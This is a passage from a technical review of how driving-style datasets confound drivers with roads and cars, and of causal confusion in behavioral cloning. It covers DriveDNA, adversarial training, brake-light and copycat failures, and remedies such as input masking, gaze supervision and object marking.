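All six original programs keep larger following distances than the human reference, but all six imitating copies keep smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the method can control proximity independently. The difference also still depends on x, so the same setting may have different effects in different scenes. Because the styles come from programs, the method removes scene differences but does not show what an aggressive person would do.

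### Drivers who rate themselves

Ratings from people avoid fixed thresholds, but the road can affect them too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *100 Drivers, 2200 km*, had 100 people drive the same car along the same 22 km route in Changchun, China, with 14.4 km of city roads and 7.6 km of highway. Each driver then rated their own aggressiveness from 1 (strictly following the rules) to 5 (often breaking them for excitement). An expert who rode in the car rated every driver on the same scale.

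About half of the drivers rated their city driving a 3, and most gave their highway driving a higher rating. The expert's ratings hardly changed between the two. Zhang and colleagues explain that people feel they drive more aggressively on the highway, while the expert compared drivers with one another. The questionnaire had also asked the drivers to compare themselves with others, but this instruction didn't remove the effect of the road.

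The expert's steady ratings don't prove that the drivers were wrong. If all 100 people became more aggressive on the highway, a rater who compared them only with one another would give the same ratings as before. The expert also rated both parts of a single trip, so an impression from one part could have influenced the rating of the other. The data don't show whether the highway changed the driving or only how drivers judged it.

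The choice of rater affects the labels. For their tests on city driving, Zhang and colleagues averaged the driver's and the expert's ratings, rounding halves up. If they did the same for the highway, and a driver's own rating rose from 3 to 4 while the expert's stayed at 3, the label would also rise from 3 to 4, because the average of 3.5 rounds up.

An earlier analysis of the same drivers shows why fixed thresholds fail across different types of road. In *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a statistical model to find three styles in ten-second stretches of driving. They fitted the model separately to city and highway driving, then named each style based on its measurements.

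| | Calm, city | Aggressive, city | Calm, highway | Aggressive, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 43.2 | 59.0 | 84.1 | 106.4 |
| Mean forward acceleration (m/s²) | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Calm highway driving is 25 km/h faster than aggressive city driving, so a single speed threshold would classify it as more aggressive. Acceleration has the opposite bias, since "normal" city driving has a higher mean acceleration (0.59) than aggressive highway driving. Replacing speed with acceleration and jerk, which Zheng and colleagues prefer, would therefore not fix the labels for an everyday log, because a model could then mistake city driving for aggressive driving.

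## Telling a driver's style from the route and the car

Driver identity is a safer label than "aggressive" or "conservative" because nobody has to set a threshold or judge a clip to assign it. *DriveDNA*, the log of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 car models, includes this label. Wang and colleagues used it to find out how much of the apparent style in a log comes from the driver and how much comes from the car and the road.

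Their benchmark tests whether models can recognize drivers and predict how a car will move. It does not test reward learning, but its results are relevant because developers build rewards from similar representations of drivers. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model that turns a driven path into ten style measurements, then fine-tuned a planning program to produce paths whose measurements were closer to a particular person's.

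In *Drive My Way*, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder to match each driver's written profile to recordings of that person's driving and to nobody else's. The planner then uses the encoded profile to reproduce that driver's style, and the reward is higher the closer its actions are to the driver's. In both projects everyone drove the same routes, so the place could not identify the driver. But the recordings in *Drive My Way* include front-camera images. In an everyday log, such images would show the streets each person uses, and the encoder could match profiles to those streets instead of to driving style.

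### How the benchmark defines style

*DriveDNA* defines style as a stable, driver-specific pattern in how the car moves under comparable conditions. The definition uses the car's motion because pedal and steering inputs are hard to compare between cars.

The recorders run driver-assistance software, so Wang and colleagues removed all periods in which the car was driving itself. That left 975 hours, and the cars were moving for 581 of them. The median driver contributed about 20 minutes of moving time, and ten people account for 39% of the total.

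They divided the moving parts into 62,674 one-minute windows from 428 drivers. Each window gets the first context in this list that fits:

- **stop-and-go:** the car stands still for more than 10% of the time
- **curve:** the sharpest bends have a radius below about 100 meters
- **car-following:** a vehicle is ahead for more than half the time, with a typical gap under 3.5 seconds
- **high-speed:** the average speed is above 90 km/h
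- **urban:** the average speed is below 54 km/h
- **free driving:** everything else

Eight behaviors, such as hard braking and close following, are then labeled by percentile within their context, and the bottom fifth counts as low. Reviewers watched video of 240 windows and agreed with 93% of the labels they could judge. Their agreement confirms that a driver braked hard in a given window, but not that the driver usually does.

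These contexts also depend partly on the driver. Someone who averages 95 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit is put in the high-speed group with motorway drivers, where that speed looks ordinary.

The benchmark has three main tasks:

- **Recognition:** given one to ten minutes of driving by a person who was not in the training data, find that person in other drives.
- **Prediction:** given five seconds of motion, predict the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path over the next one to five seconds.
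- **Matched comparison:** decide whether two windows recorded in similar conditions have the same driver.

Recognition and matched comparison use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random same-driver pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-driver pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In the motorway-and-town log, the road-only scorer's accuracies of 90% overall and 50% on same-road pairs are AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.5.

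### Comparing drivers in similar conditions

The matched test is the same check on real data. Wang and colleagues grouped windows by car model, context and speed band, and grouped car-following windows by the gap to the car ahead as well. They drew 14,868 pairs from these groups, half with the same driver on two drives and half with two drivers.

They compared three main kinds of model. The simplest uses descriptors, which are summary statistics of the car's signals. The motion encoder is a neural network trained to tell drivers apart using 17 signals, including speed, acceleration and steering. The video model's only input is footage of the road ahead. The last column shows how much of each model's improvement over guessing remains after matching.

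| Model | AUROC, unmatched | AUROC, matched | Lead over 0.5 that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | 0.707 | 0.550 | 24% |
| Video model | 0.937 | 0.675 | 40% |
| Best motion encoder | 0.935 | 0.811 | 71% |

Without matching, the video model and the motion encoder appear equally good at recognizing drivers. Matching reveals that the video model depends much more on the conditions. The motion encoder still recognizes drivers well after matching, so everyday logs probably contain information about individual style.

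The size of each drop is less certain. The unmatched test uses five minutes of earlier driving per person, while the matched test compares two single minutes, so all the models may lose some accuracy because they have less driving to compare.

Matching on speed and following distance can also remove real style. It groups a tailgater's windows with other windows of close following, where the short gap no longer distinguishes the driver. This may partly explain the descriptors' collapse, since they summarize the same quantities.

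The matching leaves some context in place. One speed band runs from 36 to 72 km/h, which covers both town streets and country roads. An AI model that labeled video frames found the same road type in matched pairs 1.68 times as often as in random pairs, but the same traffic density only 1.21 times as often. The pairs are also not matched on location, and two drives by one commuter may follow the same road, which drives by two strangers rarely do. The score of 0.811 could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of style.

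Wang and colleagues used matching only for testing. Each training batch contains four windows from each of 16 drivers, who are not matched by road or car, so the encoder can separate many of them by context. Filling each batch with drivers of the same car model in the same context would make context much less useful for telling them apart, but the team did not try this. Matched pairs would help a reward model in the same way.

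### Looking for the route in the representation

A leakage probe is a small model trained to predict something unwanted, such as the car or the route, from an already trained model's representation. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could identify the route at 347 times the chance rate from the video representation and at 197 times the chance rate for motion signals.

A model can score many times chance just by recognizing drivers, so these numbers are not decisive. The benchmark defines this kind of leakage by individual drive, and each drive has one driver. Suppose D drivers recorded N drives in total, so a random guess is right with probability 1/N. A model that recognizes every driver by style and then guesses among that person's drives is right with probability D/N, which is D times chance. With several hundred drivers, such a model could reach several hundred times chance without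 recognizing any place.

Comparing only drivers of the same car model gives better evidence. The motion encoder's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.887 in this comparison, because the car no longer helped identify the driver. The video model's AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.962. The drivers' streets were no more alike than before, so the video model could still use them. Place recognition is the most plausible explanation for the video model's performance, given this result and its large drop in the matched test.

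Wang and colleagues also suspected that another encoder, trained to make its representation of the car's signals agree with the video, had learned context from the video. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.683 after matching. But the AUROC of an encoder trained without video or driver labels fell slightly more, from 0.907 to 0.740, so the drop does not support their suspicion.

### Subtracting what is normal for the situation

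Residualizing keeps all the data and subtracts the expected behavior from the observed behavior:

residual = observed behavior − average behavior for that context, speed range and vehicle.

A population model, fitted to all drivers together, predicts the average behavior for a given route and car. In *DriveDNA*, these models explained 29% to 60% of the variance in simple behavior statistics, so much of the apparent difference between drivers comes from where and what they drive. The residuals, which are what remains after subtracting the predictions, still identified drivers at four times the chance rate. With context left in, the best motion encoder identified the right driver 44% of the time, about 33 times chance.

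This method can subtract too much when certain people seek out certain roads. If aggressive driving in the motorway-and-town log counts as 1 and calm driving as 0, the average is 0.9 on the motorway, where 90% of the clips are aggressive, and 0.1 in town.

| Clip | Observed | Average for the road | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive, motorway | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| calm, motorway | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
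| aggressive, town | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| calm, town | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The residuals preserve the full difference between aggressive and calm driving on the same road, but they make an aggressive town driver look far more aggressive than an equally aggressive motorway driver. Correcting for the road this way may be reasonable if motorways cause aggression. If aggressive people prefer motorways, however, it hides a real difference between town and motorway drivers, as percentile labels do.

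Comparing how the same people drive on both roads would give a better estimate of the road's effect, because the driver stays constant. The same approach could separate the driver's effect from the car's, but it needs people who drive several cars.

### Training against the vehicle

Adversarial training tries to remove the unwanted information while the model learns. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a widely used version. A shared network turns each input into a representation. One classifier uses the representation to predict the label, and another uses it to predict the context. The context classifier tries to reduce its own error, while the shared network minimizes

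E = L(label) − λ L(context),

where each L is a prediction loss and λ sets how strongly the network works against the context classifier. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the context classifier's training signal before it reaches the shared network. The network then changes in whatever direction makes the context harder to predict.

Ganin and colleagues designed the method for labeled data from one setting and unlabeled data from another. In a toy example, they trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points and tested them on the crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarial one classified them all correctly. The original and rotated data each had equal numbers of points in the two crescents, so hiding the rotation removed no information about the label. Researchers have since used the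 method in reward models for chat logs.

In *DriveDNA*, the label is the driver and the context is the vehicle. Before any adversarial training, a probe identified the car model, out of more than 60, from the motion encoder's representation at 2.6 times the chance rate. Adversarial training could not reduce the probe's accuracy further, and it made the representation less useful, though Wang and colleagues do not report by how much.

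They attribute the remaining leakage to most people driving one car. If a representation identifies the driver, it also identifies the car, and removing all trace of the car would remove most of what identifies the driver. The amount of leakage is also uncertain, because they report elsewhere that motion signals predict the vehicle at 56 times chance and do not reconcile the two figures. With 60 equally common models, 2.6 times chance would mean 4% accuracy, and 56 times chance 93%.

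Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain the cost in general terms. They studied attempts to hide demographic groups from predictive models. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses it must give positive predictions at the same rate in both. When the true rates π₀ and π₁ differ, the error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

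e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

In the motorway-and-town log, the rates of aggressive driving are 0.9 and 0.1, so a scorer whose output carries no information about the road must have error rates on the two roads that add up to at least 0.8. With equal numbers of clips from each road, its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The scorer that uses only the road reaches 90%, so removing road information completely would hurt accuracy on this log more than the shortcut does.

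A milder alternative hides the context only among examples with the same label. Aggressive motorway clips must then look like aggressive town clips in the representation, but it may still reflect that aggressive driving is more common on motorways. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, Parikh and colleagues found that hiding the group completely lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79, while hiding it within each label lowered AUROC only to 0.86.

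This version needs each label to occur in more than one context, because otherwise it has nothing to compare. Only 20 of the 428 drivers in *DriveDNA*'s windows appear in more than one car model. This version can also erase differences of degree. If aggressive driving is more extreme on motorways, treating all "aggressive" clips alike removes that difference, which a reward for a graded attribute needs to keep.

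The success of adversarial training is hard to judge because the shared network learns to defeat one particular classifier. *PASS* (2025) reports that methods for hiding private attributes worked against the classifier used in training but much less well against a newly trained one. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a simple new probe recovered considerable information about the attributes that training was meant to suppress. Testing with a new probe is therefore necessary, but Parikh and colleagues caution that finding information in a representation does not prove that the model uses it as a shortcut.

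### Choosing signals that reveal less about the car

A simpler remedy is to use the curvature of the path as an input instead of the steering angle. To follow a bend with a radius of 100 meters, a car with a 2.7-meter wheelbase must turn its front wheels by about 1.5 degrees. The driver turns the steering wheel by 23 degrees if the steering ratio is 15, but by only 19 degrees if it is 12. The steering angle therefore depends on the car, while the curvature of the path is the same for both cars.

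In *DriveDNA*, a probe identified the car model from steering angle at 2.3 times chance, but did no better than chance from path curvature. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing signals like path curvature reduced dependence on the vehicle more than adversarial training and the other methods they tried.

They also removed a clue unrelated to driving, the format of the logs. The recorders used two formats, depending partly on the car and the device's software. In an early version of the data, a probe could predict the format with an AUROC of 0.607. After they decoded every drive from the same format, the AUROC fell to 0.500.

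However, the best encoder still uses signals that depend on the car. In one test of a trained encoder, removing the steering inputs lowered its recognition score from 0.916 to 0.856, and removing the pedal inputs lowered it to 0.859. The score fell only to 0.903 without speed and acceleration, and to 0.908 without curvature. Steering and pedal use may reflect real habits, and other signals can partly replace the ones removed. But accelerator data exist for only 40% of drives and brake data for 57%, depending on the car, so whether a signal is present can also reveal something about the car.

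Giving the model the vehicle's identity did not help either. In the prediction task, a learned description of the car lowered accuracy for new drivers by 0.9% to 1.4%, apparently because the model overfit to the cars in the training data.

### When each driver has one car

The recordings in each matched pair come from the same car model, but not necessarily the same car. A same-driver pair usually comes from one car and one recorder, while a different-driver pair usually comes from two of each. Worn brakes or a slightly tilted recorder could therefore help the model tell drivers apart, even though neither is part of a driver's style.

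Wang and colleagues had only seven people who had driven several car models, and used them to test whether the model could recognize a driver in a different vehicle. When they trained it on a person's driving in one vehicle and tested it in another, the average AUROC was 0.750 (95% CI 0.64 to 0.86), compared with 0.816 (95% CI 0.74 to 0.90) within one vehicle. Some information about the driver carries over to another car, but seven people are too few to show how much is lost.

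*DriveDNA-Sample*, a small extract from the log, includes about 47 hours of driving by one person in 14 car models, counting some model years separately, and driving by four other people in the same model of Honda Civic. The dataset page by Wang and colleagues also lists a companion set of 14 drivers in the same vehicle.

Earlier researchers controlled for the car and the route in advance. *Mobile IMUs Reveal Driver's Identity From Vehicle Turns* (2017) describes a test in which the driver, the car and the route were changed separately and in combination. The method could tell trips apart only when the driver had changed, but each case involved just two trips. For *PDB* (2025), Wei, Qin and colleagues recorded 12 people driving the same car on the same route.

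In *Estimating Driver Personality Traits from On-Road Driving Data*, Kimura, Yoshihara and colleagues (2023) analyzed drives by 23 older people along a set route, treating main roads and intersections separately. Their estimates of a visual-attention score had a correlation of 0.708 with the real scores. But they computed up to 17,051 measurements for only 23 people, so the result needs confirmation in a larger group.

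*A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) criticizes fixed routes as artificial. As a compromise, its dataset of 16 drivers in four vehicles includes both everyday driving and a fixed route. Researchers could use the fixed route to check whether a style learned from everyday driving belongs to the driver.

### Recognizing a driver without predicting the driving

A representation that recognizes the right person may not help a car drive like that person. When Wang and colleagues gave their best recognition embedding to a model that predicts acceleration and path curvature, the predictions became 0.2% worse. A driver summary learned as part of the prediction task improved them by 0.4% to 1.4%, so the log contains some useful information about how individuals will drive.

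The difference is plausible because recognition needs only features that distinguish drivers, and these can be small ones that hardly affect the car's path. A recognition embedding can also place two drivers far apart without indicating which is more aggressive, so a reward for aggressiveness would still need labels or comparisons.

Dong and colleagues avoided this gap by training their reward model on measurable features of driving. Fine-tuning with this reward raised the average similarity between the planner's driving and the target driver's from 0.665 to 0.680, on a scale where 1 means identical. The gain is small, but in a study with 50 participants, the personalized version won 76% of comparisons with the original planner on one route and 72% on another. Removing the map of the surroundings from the reward model's inputs lowered the similarity only to 0.679. All the drivers had used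 the same routes, so there was little need to separate style from place.

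## Imitation learners that copy the wrong cue

Behavioral cloning trains a policy from recorded driving without a reward model, by teaching it to predict what an expert did in each situation. Like a reward model, a cloned policy can rely on something that accompanies the right action instead of what causes it. The error is easier to observe in a cloned policy because the policy acts on its predictions.

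*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two policies learn from the same drives. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's braking well on recorded data, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other brakes only when the indicator is already on.

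Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for pedestrians ten times, for 20 frames each time. In every frame, an indicator light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong in the ten frames where braking starts and the ten frames just after it ends, so it is right 98% of the time. But when the policy drives the car, the light starts off, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off.

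### Why the light predicts braking

De Haan and colleagues identify the confounder as the recent past (the previous observation and action). When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, which turns on the brake indicator light in the next frame. The driver keeps braking because the pedestrian is still there. The past therefore influences both the light and the driver's next action, but the light doesn't affect the driver.

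This correlation holds while the expert is driving. Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light. To keep working, the policy must predict P(A | do(X)), the expert's action A when someone deliberately sets the inputs X, instead of P(A | X), the action that accompanied those inputs in the recordings. If someone switched on the light while the road was clear, the expert would not brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions only if it has identified exactly the inputs the expert uses.

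Statistical tests on the recordings may not identify these inputs. A common test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues ran it on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. Two inputs that the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the next action, and a spurious one carried 0.654 bits. Once the past was accounted for, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the spurious input carried the most. None of them would count as a cause under this test.

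It fails because the car's previous state and action completely determine its current state. The data never contain the same previous state and action followed by two different current states, so overlap is missing, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not provide it.

### More input, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of a misleading input on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were trained programs. For each task, two networks of identical design learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, as one or more extra numbers or as a symbol on the game screen.

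All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted on their own, the networks that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol had the lower error on held-out data but scored worse in the game.

Because the researchers added the misleading input themselves, these tests show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. For a more realistic case, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent positions.

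| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Giving the policy history improved its validation perplexity by 16% but cut the distance it drove by 46%. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop, because the policy with history predicted unseen recordings better. The table doesn't show which cue that policy used, but its previous actions are a plausible candidate, because recent positions indicate how the car has been moving.

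### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues begins by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. For each training example, the procedure draws a random mask G, a list of zeros and ones, and hides every input whose entry is zero. The network minimizes

E_G[ℓ(f(X ⊙ G, G), A)],

where ⊙ multiplies the inputs and the mask entry by entry and ℓ is the prediction error. The network f also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, and the trained network contains a policy for each.

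The next step is to find the best mask, either by trial runs or by expert queries. In a trial run, the policy for one mask acts for a whole episode and earns a total reward. Linear regression on these totals estimates how much each input helps, and the search then favors masks that keep the helpful inputs.

Suppose a driving policy has two inputs, the pedestrian and the brake light. It earns 10 points when it sees only the pedestrian and nothing under the other three masks. Runs with the pedestrian visible then average 5 points more than runs without, and runs with the light visible average 5 points less, so the search keeps the pedestrian and hides the light. With 30 inputs, the regression needs about 30 weights, while testing every mask would take about a billion trials.

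Expert queries don't require a reward. The procedure runs the masked policies to collect situations, selects those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do. For example, a pedestrian might be in the road while the brake light is off. If the expert brakes, that is evidence against every mask under which the policy follows the light.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both searches found the correct inputs. After tens of episodes, trial runs brought performance close to that of a network without the misleading input. Trial runs also helped in all three Atari games and closed the gap completely in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries did not work in the games. De Haan and colleagues say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the score.

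Both searches have substantial drawbacks. Trial runs let bad policies act, which would be dangerous on a real road. They also need a reliable reward, and if a reward model learned from logs supplied it, that model's errors would affect the choice of mask. Expert queries need someone available to answer them.

Masking also requires inputs that each describe one aspect of the scene, because hiding an input that mixes a cause with a spurious feature removes both. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the scores somewhat. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They validated the remedy only in simplified synthetic settings and leave realistic ones to future work.

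### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that cloned policies could perform complex maneuvers, even in unfamiliar environments. But they found failures to generalize, which they attribute partly to the lack of a causal model. One such failure is the inertia problem, in which a policy that receives the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

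Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames per second, and pulls away in the last frame. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't move" is right in 299 of the 300 frames, but a policy that follows it never moves again once it has stopped. A reward model trained to prefer *StyleDrive*'s "conservative" scenes could also teach a car to stand still, but the cause would be faulty labels, whereas every recorded action in the red-light example is correct.

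Codevilla and colleagues proposed training the same network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages the network to extract visual cues related to speed, such as traffic lights and clear road ahead, so the policy depends less on the measured speed. But the measured speed remains an input, so the policy can still use it as a shortcut.

### Policies that repeat their last action

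Removing the speed input would not be enough for a policy that sees several frames, because it can infer its recent motion from them. The policy can then repeat its previous action instead of responding to the scene, a failure that Wen, Lin and colleagues call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover the previous action from its inputs.

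Wen and colleagues tested cloned policies on six simulated robots. The policies received the joint positions from the last two frames, but not the velocities. To detect copying, the researchers trained a network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. For the two-legged Walker2D, the prediction error was about a fifth as large. Some policies cloned for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never got it moving.

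Withholding the history is a poor remedy in these tasks, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. In Walker2D, the imitation learner earned a reward of 363 with one frame and 592 with two, compared with the expert's 2,428.

Wen and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which *DriveDNA* also tried as a way to remove traces of the vehicle. An encoder is trained to represent the frames in a way that predicts the next action but keeps an adversary from recovering the previous one.

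Hiding the previous action completely would also remove much of what predicts the next one, since the two are often almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action too, so the encoder is trained to remove only information specific to the previous action. This resembles hiding a driver's context only among examples with the same label. A further penalty limits how much information the representation can carry.

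The table gives the average reward per episode. For comparison, it includes DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, and the learner trains on those labels.

| Robot | Cloning with history | Wen and colleagues' method | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
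| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The method improved on plain cloning for every robot, without expert queries or trial runs. In Hopper, Wen and colleagues also trained a separate predictor to recover the previous action from the representation and the next action together. It did no better than it did with the next action alone.

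In Hopper, adding only the adversary raised the error on held-out expert actions from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Someone choosing between these two policies by held-out accuracy would have picked the one with the lower reward.

The method works only if developers already know that the previous action is the misleading cue. Wen and colleagues used a car at a traffic light to explain the problem, but did not test the method on driving. They reported that the improvement was not significant in experiments with image inputs, which a driving policy would usually need.

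### Wrong cues or unfamiliar situations

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the root cause is instead covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the right action for each input stays the same. Feedback produces this shift because each action affects what the learner sees next. A small mistake can lead to a situation that is rare in the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely.

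On this account, developers should correct the distribution of the training data and do not need to find out which inputs are causes. One proposed method weights each demonstrated situation by its density ratio, which is how often the learner encounters the situation relative to how often the expert did. In the 1,000-frame recording, only ten frames show the driver starting to brake for a pedestrian while the light is off. When a policy that copies the light drives, the light is always off, so these frames would receive much more weight and copying the light would no longer give a low error.

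This correction requires a bounded density ratio. If the learner meets situations that never occur in the demonstrations, there are no examples of them to reweight, so this method too needs a form of overlap. The framework also assumes one-step recoverability, which roughly means that the expert can undo a mistake with a single action. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a very strong requirement.

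The two accounts are partly compatible, since de Haan and colleagues also hold that distribution shift makes a wrong cue harmful. The accounts differ on whether identifying the cue is necessary.

Some of de Haan and colleagues' results support the covariate-shift account. DAgger doesn't single out any input, yet it overcame the misleading previous action after hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its behavior resembles the expert's, did about equally well with and without the misleading input. Correcting the distribution can therefore be enough, but it can take many more episodes than finding the wrong cue. On Hopper, GAIL took about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for the mask search.

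These comparisons don't establish the cause, because data from the learner's own runs also break the link between the cue and the action. A better test would change only the cue, for example by switching the brake light on or off in otherwise identical images. If the action changed, the policy would be relying on the light. If the action stayed the same and the policy still failed on the road, accumulating errors would be the more likely explanation.

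Causal confusion can occur without feedback. The reward models of Hwang and colleagues only scored fixed comparisons, so their outputs could not affect later inputs, but the models still made many errors when the researchers swapped the colors of two cubes. Feedback is central to the inertia and copycat problems, however, because the misleading cue there comes from the policy's own actions.

### Intervening on the starting state

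In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for spurious inputs without querying the expert or using rewards. They randomize the starting state of each demonstration and then let the expert act. If the expert uses an input, some part of the starting state should affect both that input and the expert's early actions. The method hides any input without such a link.

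Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on images that contained a marker showing the previous action. At the first step there is no previous action, so the marker was random and unrelated to the starting state. With 1,000 demonstrations of balancing a pole on a cart, the method correctly hid the marker, and the policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the marker covered by hand. With 2,000 demonstrations of a two-jointed arm, the method clearly beat plain cloning but did not perform as well as covering the marker by hand. They attribute this gap to imperfect separation of the features in the images.

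They prove that, with unlimited data and under several assumptions, the method does not hide an input that the expert uses. The main practical obstacle is that the intervention requires choosing starting states. Researchers can do this in a simulator, but a behavior log contains only the situations people happened to be in. If a recording starts while the driver is already braking, the brake light is correlated with road conditions from the first frame.

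### Recording where the expert looks

People can also provide information about the relevant inputs while they demonstrate a task. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, a second loss encourages the network's visual activity to match a map of the person's gaze:

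L = L(action) + λ L(gaze),

where λ sets the importance of the gaze. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

Across 15 games, this improved scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% in the normal versions and 27.1% in versions with a marker for the previous action. In driving, the improvement was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on unseen routes.

Gaze improved scores more when the marker was present, which suggests that it helps against misleading cues, but it does not remove their effect. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the marker still scored lower than plain cloning without the marker. In Demon Attack, for example, the marker reduced plain cloning's score from 733.9 to 263.2, and gaze raised it only to 436.7.

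Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer the network away from a marker in the corner of the screen, but it doesn't help when the previous action is visible in how the road ahead moves between frames, because a good driver looks at the road.

### Marking the relevant objects

In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues let people identify the relevant features more directly. Before demonstrating a task to a robot arm, a person attaches small markers to the important objects, then describes the task aloud while performing it. The method uses the markers to teach a network the objects' positions and blacks out everything in the images except the marked or mentioned objects. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

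Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. They gave about nine demonstrations when they also used markers and speech, and about 11 when they didn't. The robot succeeded in over 77% of tests with *CIVIL*, which uses the markers and speech, and in about 40% with plain cloning. Dai and colleagues matched the training data for total teaching time, so the markers and speech helped more than the extra demonstrations did. However, eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

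In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block from the middle of a table after training on demonstrations in which the block was only at the sides. *CIVIL* almost always succeeded after 120 demonstrations, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra training images that showed the block in random places and were labeled with its position. These images contained no demonstrated actions, but they could teach the network to locate a block in the middle.

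Marking the relevant objects works when people know what they are responding to and can point to it. A person demonstrating a task can mark a cup, but for a log of everyday driving, someone would have to mark the objects afterward and might not know what the driver had noticed.

### Whether the fixes transfer

A newer form of the problem arises when a small network learns to correct a large robot model. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues have a human operator take over when the robot makes a mistake. The small network learns the difference

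Δ = a_human − a_base,

where a_human is the operator's action and a_base is the action the large model intended. If the small network receives a_base as an input, it can produce the second term simply by reversing the sign. Adding the correction to a_base then cancels the large model's contribution, so the small network has to learn the operator's entire action from a few examples. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary behavioral cloning, and more data does not remove the shortcut.

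One solution is to withhold the large model's proposed action, a_base, from the correction network and provide only the size of the movement it calls for. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised this to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the network also received a_base.

In a November 2026 review of earlier work, Guo and colleagues conclude that no fix has been shown to transfer from one instance of causal confusion to another. They had a reason to stress the limits of other fixes because they were presenting their own, but comparisons by Wen and colleagues support their conclusion. Wen and colleagues could run de Haan and colleagues' mask search on four robots, and it scored below plain cloning on all four, although some of the differences were small. They attribute the lower scores to the search's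 failure to separate the inputs into distinct features.

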